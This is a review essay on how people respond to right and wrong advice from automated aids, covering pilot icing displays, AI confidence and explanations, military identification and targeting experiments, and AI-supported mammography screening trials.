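Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, made the same comparison with 27 pilots. Each flew 20 simulated approaches, most with ice building up on the wings or tail. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that told them how to respond. The location matters because recovering from a stall caused by ice on the tail requires nearly the opposite response to recovering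 from an ordinary wing stall.

Accurate information on either display helped pilots, but inaccurate information left them worse off than having no aid. Inaccurate information did more harm on the command display, and also when the type of icing was unfamiliar. Pilots stalled 30% of the time without an aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. Inaccurate information therefore raised the stall rate about five times as much as accurate information lowered it. The aid was right 70% of the time, but if those rates applied to all the approaches, it would still have raised the overall stall rate from 30% to about 39%.

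Sarter and Schroeder conclude that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. The likely reason, as with Rovira and colleagues' list of distances, is that a pilot who reads "ice on the tail" still has to choose a response and may notice the mistake while doing so. But the status display in the icing experiment offered only limited protection because it already named a diagnosis. A pilot who believed the ice was on the tail when it was on the wings could reason correctly from that belief and still stall.

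The choice can also depend on how much time the pilot has. A command saves the pilot a step, so when a stall is seconds away, it may be worth accepting some wrong commands to get a faster response.

The format of a status display also matters. In *Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays*, Coury and Boulette (1992) had 20 people identify the state of a system from four readings, shown either as digits or as the shape of a polygon. Coury's earlier work had found that people were faster with the polygon than with digits when the readings clearly pointed to one state, but slower when the readings were ambiguous. A display that suits clear cases may therefore be a poor choice for uncertain ones, where people most need help.

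### How sure the machine is

A machine can also show how likely its answer is to be right. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied this with more than 1,500 online participants, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were mostly positive or answered logic questions from the entrance test for American law schools. The researchers chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, at 84% for the reviews and 65% for the logic questions. Participants earned bonuses for accuracy, and those judging reviews were told after each one whether they were right.

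On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. They were also more accurate than either alone on the other two tasks. This is a clear example of complementary performance, which is rare elsewhere.

The beer reviews show how confidence could help. On the 25 reviews where the AI was most confident, it was right 24 times. On the other 25, it was right only 18 times. Someone who followed the AI on the confident half and relied on their own judgement, right 82% of the time, on the rest would get about 44.5 of the 50 right. That is 89%, exactly what people achieved. (The calculation assumes that people are equally accurate on both halves, and it doesn't prove that they used this strategy. Only 22% of the participants whose comments the researchers analysed mentioned using the confidence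 figures.)

However, everyone in this experiment who saw the AI's answer also saw its confidence, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the confidence figures. Bartlett and McCarley tested this with coloured dots and found that confidence figures made little difference. The AI's original figures were also poorly calibrated, and Bansal and colleagues had to correct them using reviews with known answers. A warning centre would have few past attacks to use for this.

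### Explanations

Other participants in the same experiment also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the AI highlighted the words that supported its answer. For the logic questions, a researcher wrote a short argument for each answer the AI gave, whether or not the answer was right.

None of the explanations made people significantly more accurate than the confidence figures alone. On the beer reviews, people were right 88% of the time with highlighted words and 89% without them. Explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. If the AI misread a negative review as positive, the highlights would pick out the review's few kind words, giving the reader only reasons to accept the mistake.

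The book reviews were an exception, where highlighted words raised accuracy by about 5 points when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews unaided, so they may have learned to rely on it less.

Bansal and colleagues tried two remedies: highlighting the evidence for both answers, and doing so only when the AI was unsure. The second made people less likely to agree with the AI in those cases, but it did not significantly improve their overall accuracy. People warned that an answer is doubtful still have to find the right one. Explanations written by a person did no better, although participants liked them more.

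*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) found a similar effect in a task where people predicted house prices. After first predicting a price alone, people who saw no explanation stayed closer to their own figure. Those who saw a common type of explanation, which shows how much each feature of a house contributed to the AI's prediction, tended to move closer to that prediction. An explanation can therefore counteract the tendency to stick with an initial answer, but this improves judgement only when the AI is more accurate than the person.

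Language models can now write arguments about almost anything, like those shown with the logic questions. Shaw and Nave's chatbot justified every answer, so their experiments can't separate the effect of the justification from that of the answer. The logic questions are a closer test, and the written arguments made people less accurate on them when the AI was wrong. The participants were online workers with little at stake, but other researchers have shown explanations to Israeli military personnel and to doctors using a biased model.

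### Better judgement of advice, or just less agreement

A design can reduce the harm from wrong advice by making people less willing to accept any advice, which also reduces the benefit they get from right advice, or by making them better at telling right advice from wrong. Signal detection theory can separate these two effects if we count agreeing with right advice as a hit and agreeing with wrong advice as a false alarm.

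| | Agreed with right advice | Agreed with wrong advice | d′ for telling them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays: AI's output shown at once | 96% | 38% | 2.1 |
| X-rays: AI's output shown after a first answer | 94% | 34% | 2.0 |
| Meals: suggestion shown at once | 72% | 64% | 0.2 |
| Meals: designs that forced thought | 67% | 48% | 0.5 |

I calculated these d′ values from rounded averages, and agreement includes cases where people would have given the same answer anyway. The values are informative within each task, but the two tasks are too different to compare with each other. Changing the order shifted the radiologists' criterion. They became less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and their agreement tracked its accuracy about as well as before. The forcing designs made people less likely to agree and somewhat more selective, though they still followed nearly half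 of the wrong suggestions.

The criterion here is for agreeing with the machine, not for reporting a finding. The radiologists' readiness to report findings barely depended on the order. Those who saw the AI's output from the start detected 84% of the findings that were present and gave false alarms on 8% of those that were absent, compared with 83% and 9% for those who answered first.

Adding explanations to the confidence figures mostly shifted the criterion the other way, towards agreement. Stated confidence could help people choose which answers to doubt, but only if the figures are well calibrated and people use them. Of all these choices, showing the status instead of a command seems most likely to reduce the harm from wrong output while keeping most of the gain from right output. The icing experiment's evidence for this comes from nine pilots with each display, using an aid that was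 wrong on nearly a third of the approaches.

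## Experiments with military personnel and targeting tasks

In the 1990s the US Navy built a status display for air-defence crews and tested it on experienced officers. The display came out of Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS), a research programme the Navy began after the *Stark* and *Vincennes* incidents. Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly (1996), in *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making*, explain why aircraft are hard to identify near a coast. Crews generally don't regard an aircraft above 20,000 feet as a threat and are more suspicious of one below 10,000 feet, but many aircraft fly somewhere in between. A low-flying aircraft may slow down to improve its aim or for an innocent reason. One that doesn't respond to a radio warning may not have the equipment to receive it. A crew with complete data would use about twelve such variables, and two or three alone do little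 to identify an aircraft.

Crews also have to keep track of many aircraft at once. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the mistakes officers made in simulations with the Navy's existing equipment. They confused contact 7003 with contact 7033, or remembered a descending aircraft as climbing. Some kept their first assessment of a contact regardless of what they learned later. An aid that only displays the data can prevent the memory lapses, but officers who have stopped revising their assessments need a different kind of help.

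### A display of evidence for and against

Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison describe the prototype in *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*. It showed each contact's height, speed and past movements graphically, ranked the contacts by priority, and listed which planned responses were due and when. A panel called "basis for assessment" listed the evidence that a contact was a threat, the evidence that it wasn't, and the assumptions needed to accept either reading. For example, to treat an aircraft as a threat, a commander might have to assume that it was armed. Seeing that assumption listed might prompt the commander to send a friendly aircraft to look.

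The designers wanted officers to make the decisions, and the display let them call up the raw data on any contact. But it also classified contacts as threats or non-threats. Unlike the highlighted words in the beer-review experiment, it showed users the evidence against its answer as well as the evidence for it. Like any list, though, it gave weak evidence as much space as strong evidence.

Eight expert teams tried an early prototype in a simulator. The study focused mainly on each team's commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who helps the commanding officer direct the fight. Each team worked through two scenarios with the prototype beside its usual displays and two with the usual displays alone. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions with a great many contacts, some of them highly ambiguous.

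Observers checked once a minute and found the two officers looking at the prototype 66% of the time. They mostly used the quick-decision panels, which showed a contact's current data, past movements and planned responses. They used the list of evidence less, although officers said it helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it.

Another panel used coloured squares to show how closely a contact matched a typical threat. The officers disliked it, and the designers dropped it from the next version. It should have suited the officers, because an earlier analysis had found that 87% of the information exchanges in assessing a situation were attempts to match events to familiar patterns.

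| Measure | Effect of having the prototype |
|---|---|
| Critical contacts named early and midway through a scenario | Significantly more |
| Critical contacts named late in a scenario | No clear difference |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | Significantly more |
| Warnings to aircraft, or pointing radar at them | No difference |
| Spoken exchanges of basic sensor data | Significantly fewer |
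| Share of the talk that concerned critical contacts | No significant difference |

Five independent experts decided which contacts were critical. The officers evidently noticed these contacts sooner with the prototype, which is valuable because it leaves more time to respond. But an officer can notice that an aircraft deserves attention and still misjudge whether it is hostile. The measure is also a hit rate, so a team that named more contacts of every kind would have scored higher too.

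Morrison and colleagues interpret the extra defensive actions as a sign that teams recognised danger earlier. They may have, but the prototype also reminded officers which actions were due, so teams could have acted sooner without any change in their diagnosis. The scores may also be unreliable. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, a 1999 plan for a follow-up experiment, Johnston, Paris and Smith say that getting raters to agree is a major challenge with the index used for these scores.

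The trial gives good reason to think that better-organised data helped experienced crews keep track of crowded airspace. But it compared performance with and without the prototype, so it can't show what officers would have done if the display had wrongly labelled an airliner a threat. Evidence on wrong advice has to come from experiments in which the researchers controlled the advice.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

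In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft as friendly or enemy. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) later repeated the experiment with military cadets and described the procedure in detail in *What is Human in Judgment*. Participants learned to tell the aircraft apart by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, then ten real rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify it.

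In eight of the nine conditions, people gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. In the other condition, they received no advice and could not change their answer. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst. The experimenters described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still undergoing testing and training, and they chose at random whether the advice was right.

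Horowitz and Kahn expected people's reliance on the AI to depend on how much they knew about AI in general. People who know nothing about it may distrust it, those who know a little may think they understand it without recognising its limits, and those who know a lot should have a better idea of when to check its advice. The results broadly followed this pattern. People with the least AI background were slightly averse to the AI's advice, people with somewhat more tended to rely on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the most.

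If more knowledge causes these changes, a short introduction to AI could turn a sceptical recruit into an over-reliant one. But the experimenters didn't assign people to different levels of knowledge, and people who follow news about AI may also differ in education or confidence. We can also learn little about experts from these results, because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions on AI correctly.

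Horowitz and Kahn thought members of the public were reasonable stand-ins for the junior military personnel who would do such work. The later experiment allows a partial check of this assumption.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. The cadets changed 6.5% of their answers after advice, compared with 11.6% for the public. (The paper's descriptive tables give higher rates, 14% and 23%, but the ratio between the groups is similar.)

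It made little difference to either group whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst. The cadets switched 6.5% of the time for the AI and 6.1% for the analyst, and the public switched 12.1% and 11.1% of the time. The adviser's training did influence the cadets, who switched 8.5% of the time when the adviser was supposedly well tested and 4.6% when it wasn't. The public hardly distinguished between well-tested and less-tested advisers.

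Kahn and colleagues see this as evidence that cadets' trust is better calibrated. The cadets did respond sensibly to what they had heard. But the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other one in this experiment, so paying attention to its training couldn't help them tell right advice from wrong.

To measure errors, the researchers looked at the easier rounds, where people could check the AI's advice against the picture:

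| Easier rounds with advice from the AI | Public (1,592 rounds) | Cadets (516 rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Did not switch to the AI's right answer | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The percentages are shares of all rounds, including those in which the advice was right. If about half of the advice was wrong, the public followed around 18% of the wrong advice and cadets around 8%. Adjusting for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex gave almost the same figures.

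Kahn and colleagues call the second row algorithm aversion and conclude that it was much more common than automation bias in both groups. The row probably exaggerates algorithm aversion, because it seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the cadet's first answer. A cadet who correctly identified an aircraft, received matching advice and kept the answer would then count as averse to algorithms. Each of the 236 cadets had five easier rounds, and the AI gave advice in four of the nine conditions, so there were about 524 easier rounds with advice, close to the 516 in the table. If the AI were right at random, its advice would differ from the cadets' first answers in only half of those rounds.

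The table also gives a rough estimate of how the advice affected accuracy. If exactly half of it was right, cadets switched to a right answer about 29 times and to a wrong one 20 times, so their accuracy hardly changed. The public switched to a right answer about 78 times and to a wrong one 143 times, a loss of about 4 percentage points. Advice that is right half the time on a two-answer question contains no information, so the best policy was to ignore it. The cadets came closer to doing so, but the same reluctance to switch would have greatly reduced their accuracy with an aid that was right nine times in ten.

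### Why the cadets did better

In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, which is barely better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has no good reason to prefer their own answer to a well-tested adviser's, so some of what the researchers count as automation bias among the public may have been reasonable. The adjustment for practice scores should have accounted for much of this difference in skill, and the gap in automation bias remained, but five rounds are a crude measure of skill.

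Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's teaching about AI and about high-stakes decisions may have helped, while conceding that their experiment can't prove it. The cadets did know more about AI. However, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice in the adjusted analysis, so the evidence for this explanation is thin. (That analysis looked for a steady rise or fall and could have missed a curve like the one in the earlier experiment.)

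The two surveys were also three years apart. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because the aircraft task doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and the average person's understanding of AI has changed little. But chatbots became common in between, and young people who had used one for a year or two might have treated the AI's advice differently in 2025 than they would have in 2022.

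Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 volunteered, and none had yet served as an officer. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with sergeants and mid-career officers. They also point out that the experiment could not detect omission errors, because nobody had the chance to overlook an aircraft that the AI had failed to report. A participant who kept a first answer may have been confident in it without distrusting the AI.

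### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook and colleagues (*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, 2024) found much less resistance to bad advice. Their participants were students and online volunteers who imagined operating an armed drone. They saw a rapid series of images, each marked as enemy or civilian, and then had to recall how one of the images had been marked. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random, and they could change their answer before deciding whether to fire.

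When the robot disagreed, people reversed their identification in most cases, which made them considerably less accurate. If someone is right 70% of the time and gives way in 60% of disagreements, a robot that disagrees at random on half the images will reduce their accuracy to 46% on those images and 58% overall. Even a robot that is no worse than chance can therefore do this damage, because it makes people doubt answers that were usually right.

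These participants saw the image only for a moment and couldn't check its mark again, so they might reasonably have supposed that a machine had a better record of it. In the easier rounds of the aircraft task, by contrast, people could compare the picture with a guide to the identifying features.

People trusted a robot in the room no more than one on a screen, and they trusted the most humanlike on-screen version only modestly more than the least humanlike one. They deferred to the robot more often when they considered it intelligent.

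### Labels on a gunner's screen

The Australian Army published an experiment in which the machine's output had no detectable effect in either direction. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues recruited trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, 54 for a first round in August 2024 and 27 others for a second in September. Each trainee played a gunner covering a reconnaissance team from 500 metres away. When a person appeared on the screen, the trainee decided whether to shoot, using a mouse to aim.

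The researchers filmed actors in two settings. In one, a person in civilian or military clothes came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Some clips had no label, while others had correct or incorrect labels like those from video object-recognition software. The researchers judged decisions to shoot against Australia's rules of engagement.

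Neither the correct nor the incorrect labels significantly changed what the trainees did. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues limit this conclusion to fairly simple situations in which people feel sure of what they see. That limit seems right, since a trainee who can see a camera clearly has little use for a label. With 81 trainees, the experiment could also have missed a small effect, particularly because the researchers changed the clips between rounds.

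The trainees' instructions may have further reduced the value of the labels. Trainees could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, and the briefing warned them that civilians in the area carried weapons. A correct "rifle" label therefore didn't establish intent, and a trainee who believed it and still held fire would have been using it well.

The researchers suggest that some fears about such software are premature and some hopes for it unfounded. Both points hold for people who can see the target well. The software would be more useful, and could do more harm, when the figure is blurry in drone footage.

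### Israeli personnel and a replica of a targeting system

The largest experimental study of military personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. It reconstructed the interface and functions of an AI targeting system used by a military, and tested the replica in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The study found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike was likely to cause high collateral damage. Features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion. They also led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully, according to the abstract posted on Schneier's security blog (*AI for Military Support*, 2026).

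According to a reader's comment on the blog, the experiments compared recommendations from an AI with those from human analysts, and the second experiment added three points of source data to each scenario. The commenter also reports that participants were more likely to approve strikes if they were male, politically conservative or felt vengeful towards the adversary. If this account is accurate, approval reflected what participants wanted to do as well as what they believed about the target.

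This kind of aversion therefore needn't involve a diagnostic error. An officer may agree with the AI's assessment that a building is probably an enemy command post and still refuse to bomb it. A researcher would need to know what was in the building and what the officer believed before calling the refusal a mistaken diagnosis.

The effect of collateral damage could mean that people trust an AI less as the stakes rise, but it could also occur if their trust never changed. Suppose an officer counts a strike on a real command post as a gain of 1 and a strike on a harmless building as a loss of 4. The strike is worth approving if the probability that the target is a command post is above 80%. If a mistake would kill several families, the officer might count it as a loss of 19, which raises the threshold to 95%.

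Suppose the officer puts the probability at 96% based on an analyst's assessment and at 90% based on the AI's. With the lower threshold, the officer approves both strikes and shows no aversion to the AI. With the higher threshold, the officer approves only the strike based on the analyst's assessment. The gap in trust is 6 points in both cases, but it affects the decision only when the threshold falls between the two probabilities. To find out whether trust had fallen, researchers would have to ask officers for their probability estimates.

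The benefit of explanations is also unclear. The source data may have helped officers spot mistakes, or it may just have made them more willing to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong, as explanations did in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues.

### Why the findings differ

| Experiment | Participants | What they had to go on | What the researchers measured | Response to the machine |
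|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Adults in nine countries | Partly hidden aircraft | Changes of answer after advice | Depended on AI background |
| Kahn and colleagues | Cadets and young members of the public | The same aircraft | Changes of answer, and whether they were right | Cadets followed less wrong advice |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Students and online volunteers | Memory of a brief image | Accuracy, and decisions to fire | Most gave way when it disagreed |
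| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Australian trainee officers | A clear view of a person | Decisions to shoot | No significant effect |
| *Black Box Warfare* | Israeli military personnel | A simulated targeting system | Decisions about strikes | Aversion, which explanations reduced |

The results disagree much less once one considers how good people's own evidence was. The Australian trainees could see the person clearly and paid little attention to the labels. If accuracy in the aircraft task was the same as during practice, the cadets gave up about 10% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and the public, who were close to guessing, gave up about 35%. Holbrook's participants, who relied on memory, deferred to the machine more than half the time. One would expect this order if people rely more on a machine when they know less themselves, though the experiments also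 differed in many other ways.

Military training is a less convincing explanation because, although the cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, they were also better at recognising aircraft. The Australian trainees had no civilian comparison group. A better test would be to train civilians until they recognise aircraft as well as the cadets did, and then give both groups the same advice.

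The kind of mistake that people fear probably matters too. In Skitka's written scenarios, students tended to side with whichever source recommended action. The Israeli personnel tended to side against action when it meant a strike likely to cause many civilian casualties. Both groups seem to have avoided the error they considered worse. An experimenter who measures only how often people follow the machine could mistake this response to the stakes for a bias towards automation in the students and an aversion to it in the personnel.

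None of these decisions had real consequences, and people in the aircraft, drone and gunner experiments had only one task. In the flight experiments where people followed false prompts, they were also busy with other work. An officer who scrutinises each of a dozen recommendations in a survey may not do so on a long shift with hundreds of them. Evidence of aversion in a survey therefore does not rule out automation bias on such a shift.

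### The US Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has reported much more favourable results from its own trials, the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Crews who manage air battles worked through simulated problems with and without software that suggests courses of action. The Air Force says the software produced workable options far faster than the crews did alone.

This account comes from a service that wants to adopt such software, and the press announcement doesn't give enough detail to check how the judges scored options or how hard the problems were. The trials also tested planning rather than diagnosis, so a quick, workable option could still target the wrong aircraft. Time saved on planning might give crews more time to check what an aircraft is, but to show that this improves diagnosis, the Air Force would have to include harmless aircraft that look hostile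 in its trials and count how many the crews misidentify.

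## Trials and field data from medical diagnosis

In medicine, researchers can count the misses and false alarms that the Air Force's trials left out. If a radiologist passes a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) as normal and the woman develops breast cancer within the next year or two, researchers can find her in a cancer registry. If the radiologist recalls a woman for more tests and they find nothing, the clinic records that too. With records from hundreds of thousands of women, researchers can calculate doctors' hit rates and false-alarm rates in their ordinary work, with and without an aid. Fewer than 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, so screening is also more like the work of a warning centre, where threats are rare, than an experiment in which half the trials contain one.

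### Computer marks on mammograms

The US Food and Drug Administration approved computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammograms in 1998. The software marks suspicious spots, and the radiologist decides whether they matter. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, report that CAD spread quickly after Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, raised its payments for it in 2002. Radiologists used CAD on under 5% of US screening mammograms in 2001 and on 74% of those covered by Medicare in 2008. Early support for CAD came from laboratory studies of how many cancers the software could mark on selected images, rather than whether radiologists diagnosed better with the marks.

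Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography*, studied 43 clinics, seven of which began using computer-aided detection (CAD) between 1998 and 2002. After the change, radiologists at those seven found a slightly larger share of cancers, though the increase wasn't statistically significant. They also raised more false alarms, and biopsies rose by almost 20%. In an earlier laboratory study, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists responded to the software's marks in much the same way, on a set of cases that included cancers missed at an earlier screening.

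| | Hit rate without CAD | Hit rate with CAD | False alarms without CAD | False alarms with CAD | d′ without CAD | d′ with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory study, 19 radiologists | 32.2% | 42.1% | 16.9% | 23.9% | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Fenton and colleagues, seven clinics before and after | 80.4% | 84.0% | 9.8% | 12.8% | 2.15 | 2.13 |
| Lehman and colleagues, all radiologists | 87.3% | 85.3% | 8.6% | 8.4% | 2.51 | 2.43 |
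| Lehman and colleagues, radiologists who worked both ways | 89.6% | 83.3% | 10.4% | 9.3% | 2.52 | 2.29 |

(The d′ values follow from the pooled rates, so they are approximate.)

d′ hardly changed in the laboratory or in the seven clinics. The marks made radiologists more likely to recall women but no better at telling which of them had cancer. Fenton and colleagues compared use with non-use across all 43 clinics and found lower accuracy with CAD (an AUC of 0.871 against 0.919), although clinics that buy such software may differ from others in many ways.

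Marks from computer-aided detection (CAD) software were very weak evidence of cancer. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) reports that radiologists had to consider about 2,000 false marks for every real cancer the software marked. They recalled 156 healthy women for each additional woman whose cancer they found because of CAD.

Lehman and colleagues studied a later period, 2003 to 2009, when radiologists had more experience with computer-aided detection (CAD) and were reading digital images. Across 625,625 mammograms, radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 both with and without CAD. The extra false alarms of the earlier period had gone, perhaps because radiologists had learned to dismiss most of the software's marks, but CAD still showed no benefit.

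The last row of the table is more worrying because it compares the same radiologists with and without CAD. They missed about 17% of cancers with it and 10% without it. Lehman and colleagues point to earlier evidence that radiologists are more likely to overlook a visible cancer if the software hasn't marked it, which would be an omission error. They also advise caution about this subgroup. These radiologists read only about 46,000 mammograms without CAD, which would contain roughly 230 cancers, and they may have used CAD on the harder cases.

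Some studies favoured CAD. *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, reports a comparison in which a single radiologist caught more cancers with CAD and recalled only slightly more women. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008), a randomised trial in Britain, found that one reader with CAD detected about as many cancers as two readers without it, with a somewhat higher recall rate. Programmes that would otherwise pay for two radiologists might reasonably accept the extra recalls. Most American clinics already used only one radiologist, so CAD was an added expense for them and was worth the money only if it improved that radiologist's diagnoses.

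### The Swedish trial

Modern screening software learns from very large collections of mammograms and is much more accurate than earlier software. The best test of it so far is MASAI, a Swedish trial whose final results appeared in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports on nearly 106,000 women randomly assigned to screening with AI or to ordinary screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram.

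The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those with a score of 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

| | Two radiologists, no AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Hit rate | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

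(The detection rates come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper that summarises the trial.)

Interval cancers are cancers found after a normal screening result and before the next screening. Unlike CAD, the AI raised the hit rate without raising the false-alarm rate, so d′ rose from about 2.8 to 3.0. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

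The hit rate is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it leaves out cancers that nobody has noticed yet. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet the AI group had about 8.0 known cancers per 1,000 women and the ordinary screening group had 6.8. The difference is presumably made up of unnoticed cancers in the ordinary screening group. If these are dangerous and will turn up later, ordinary screening found only about 63% of the cancers, and the trial understates the AI's advantage. But if many would never have caused trouble, finding such cancers in the AI group did those women no good.

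Interval cancers are a better test because they did turn up. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group, a reduction of 12%, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. On this measure, the trial shows that screening with AI is not appreciably worse than screening by two radiologists, but it does not show whether AI is better.

MASAI also doesn't isolate the effect of advice on a radiologist, because the AI both marked mammograms and decided how much human attention each one would get. This sorting carries its own risk, since a cancer with a low score is read by only one radiologist. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, which examined past mammograms, found that only about 45% of interval cancers had received the top score. A newer version of the software gave the top score to more of the cancers that radiologists had found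 at screening (93.5%, up from 87.1%) but to no more of the interval cancers.

Another arrangement hides the AI's result from the radiologists so that its mistakes can't influence their own readings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes this approach in the ScreenTrustCAD study, where the software acted as an extra reader and a high score sent a case to a conference even if both radiologists had cleared it.

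### An alert that appears only after a "normal" verdict

Germany's PRAIM study, reported by Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. It tested software that gives no output on cases where its confidence is low. The software tagged more than half of the mammograms as normal and classified about 1.5% as highly suspicious. If the radiologist judged one of these highly suspicious mammograms unsuspicious, a "safety net" alert showed the suspicious region with a request for a second look.

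Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their verdict after 1,077 of them, leading to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is one cancer for every 11 alerts, compared with one for about every 2,000 CAD marks. The veterinary radiologists, by contrast, hardly ever revised a first answer. The German radiologists had good reason to take an alert seriously, because they saw one only when a high-confidence AI result contradicted their own reading, which happened on fewer than 1 in 100 mammograms in the AI group.

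The overall comparison is less secure because radiologists chose, one mammogram at a time, whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it for the mammograms already tagged as normal and went back to their old viewer for the others. Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis to correct for this, and the correction made a large difference:

| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
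| Cancers found, raw figures | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after correction | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, raw figures | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, after correction | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The correction more than doubled the gain in detection and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. It may well be right, since a placebo analysis that should have shown no effect of AI showed a difference of less than 1%. But results that depend this much on a statistical model are weaker evidence than MASAI's, and some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the software. More than half of the additional cancers were DCIS, an early form that may never become dangerous, and the data on interval cancers are not yet available.

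In PRAIM, radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose mammograms the software had tagged as normal and found 20 cancers, or one per 95 recalls. After safety-net alerts, they found one per 2.7 recalls. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that leaving the normal-tagged mammograms unread would have preserved nearly all of the gain in detection and cut recalls by 15%. That calculation can't include cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed.

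### Radiologists with a good probability in front of them

The screening trials compare whole systems. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied radiologists' own judgement in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They asked 227 professional radiologists to estimate the probability of disease from chest X-rays, and varied whether the radiologists could also see an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. They measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five specialists, because many chest conditions have no definitive test.

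The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of the two would have raised the AUC from the AI's 0.85 to 0.88. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates 18% closer to the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. Their accuracy rose when the AI gave a condition a very low probability and fell when its prediction was uncertain, and the two effects cancelled out.

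Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a modified version of Bayes's theorem:

log(final odds) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + *d* × log(own odds)

An ideal judge would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's output (*b*) and their own estimate (*d*). The radiologists' *b* was 0.26 and their *d* was 0.88. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, and the AI's output is ten times as likely if the disease is present as if it is absent. The radiologist should raise the estimate to 71%, but with these weights would raise it only to 35%.

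The AI made some estimates worse because radiologists treated its output as independent of their own reading, when both came from the same X-ray. They also gave the AI too little weight, but that can't by itself explain the harm, because adjusting an estimate in the right direction, but not far enough, still brings it closer to the truth.

An invented case shows how this can move an estimate in the wrong direction. A condition is present in 10% of patients. A radiologist sees a shadow and estimates 50%, and the AI gives 30%. Compared with the base rate, 30% looks like evidence for the disease, with a likelihood ratio of nearly 4, and a radiologist with the weights above will go up to 59%. But if the AI usually gives 60% on X-rays with a shadow like this one, 30% is evidence against the disease, and the radiologist should have lowered the estimate.

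The radiologists had read about the AI's accuracy and seen 50 examples of its output before they started, so unfamiliarity with the tool does not obviously explain their mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless someone can correct these mistakes, most cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and few to both together. The clinical history, by contrast, did improve accuracy. Radiologists therefore had useful information that the AI lacked, but had difficulty combining it with the AI's output.

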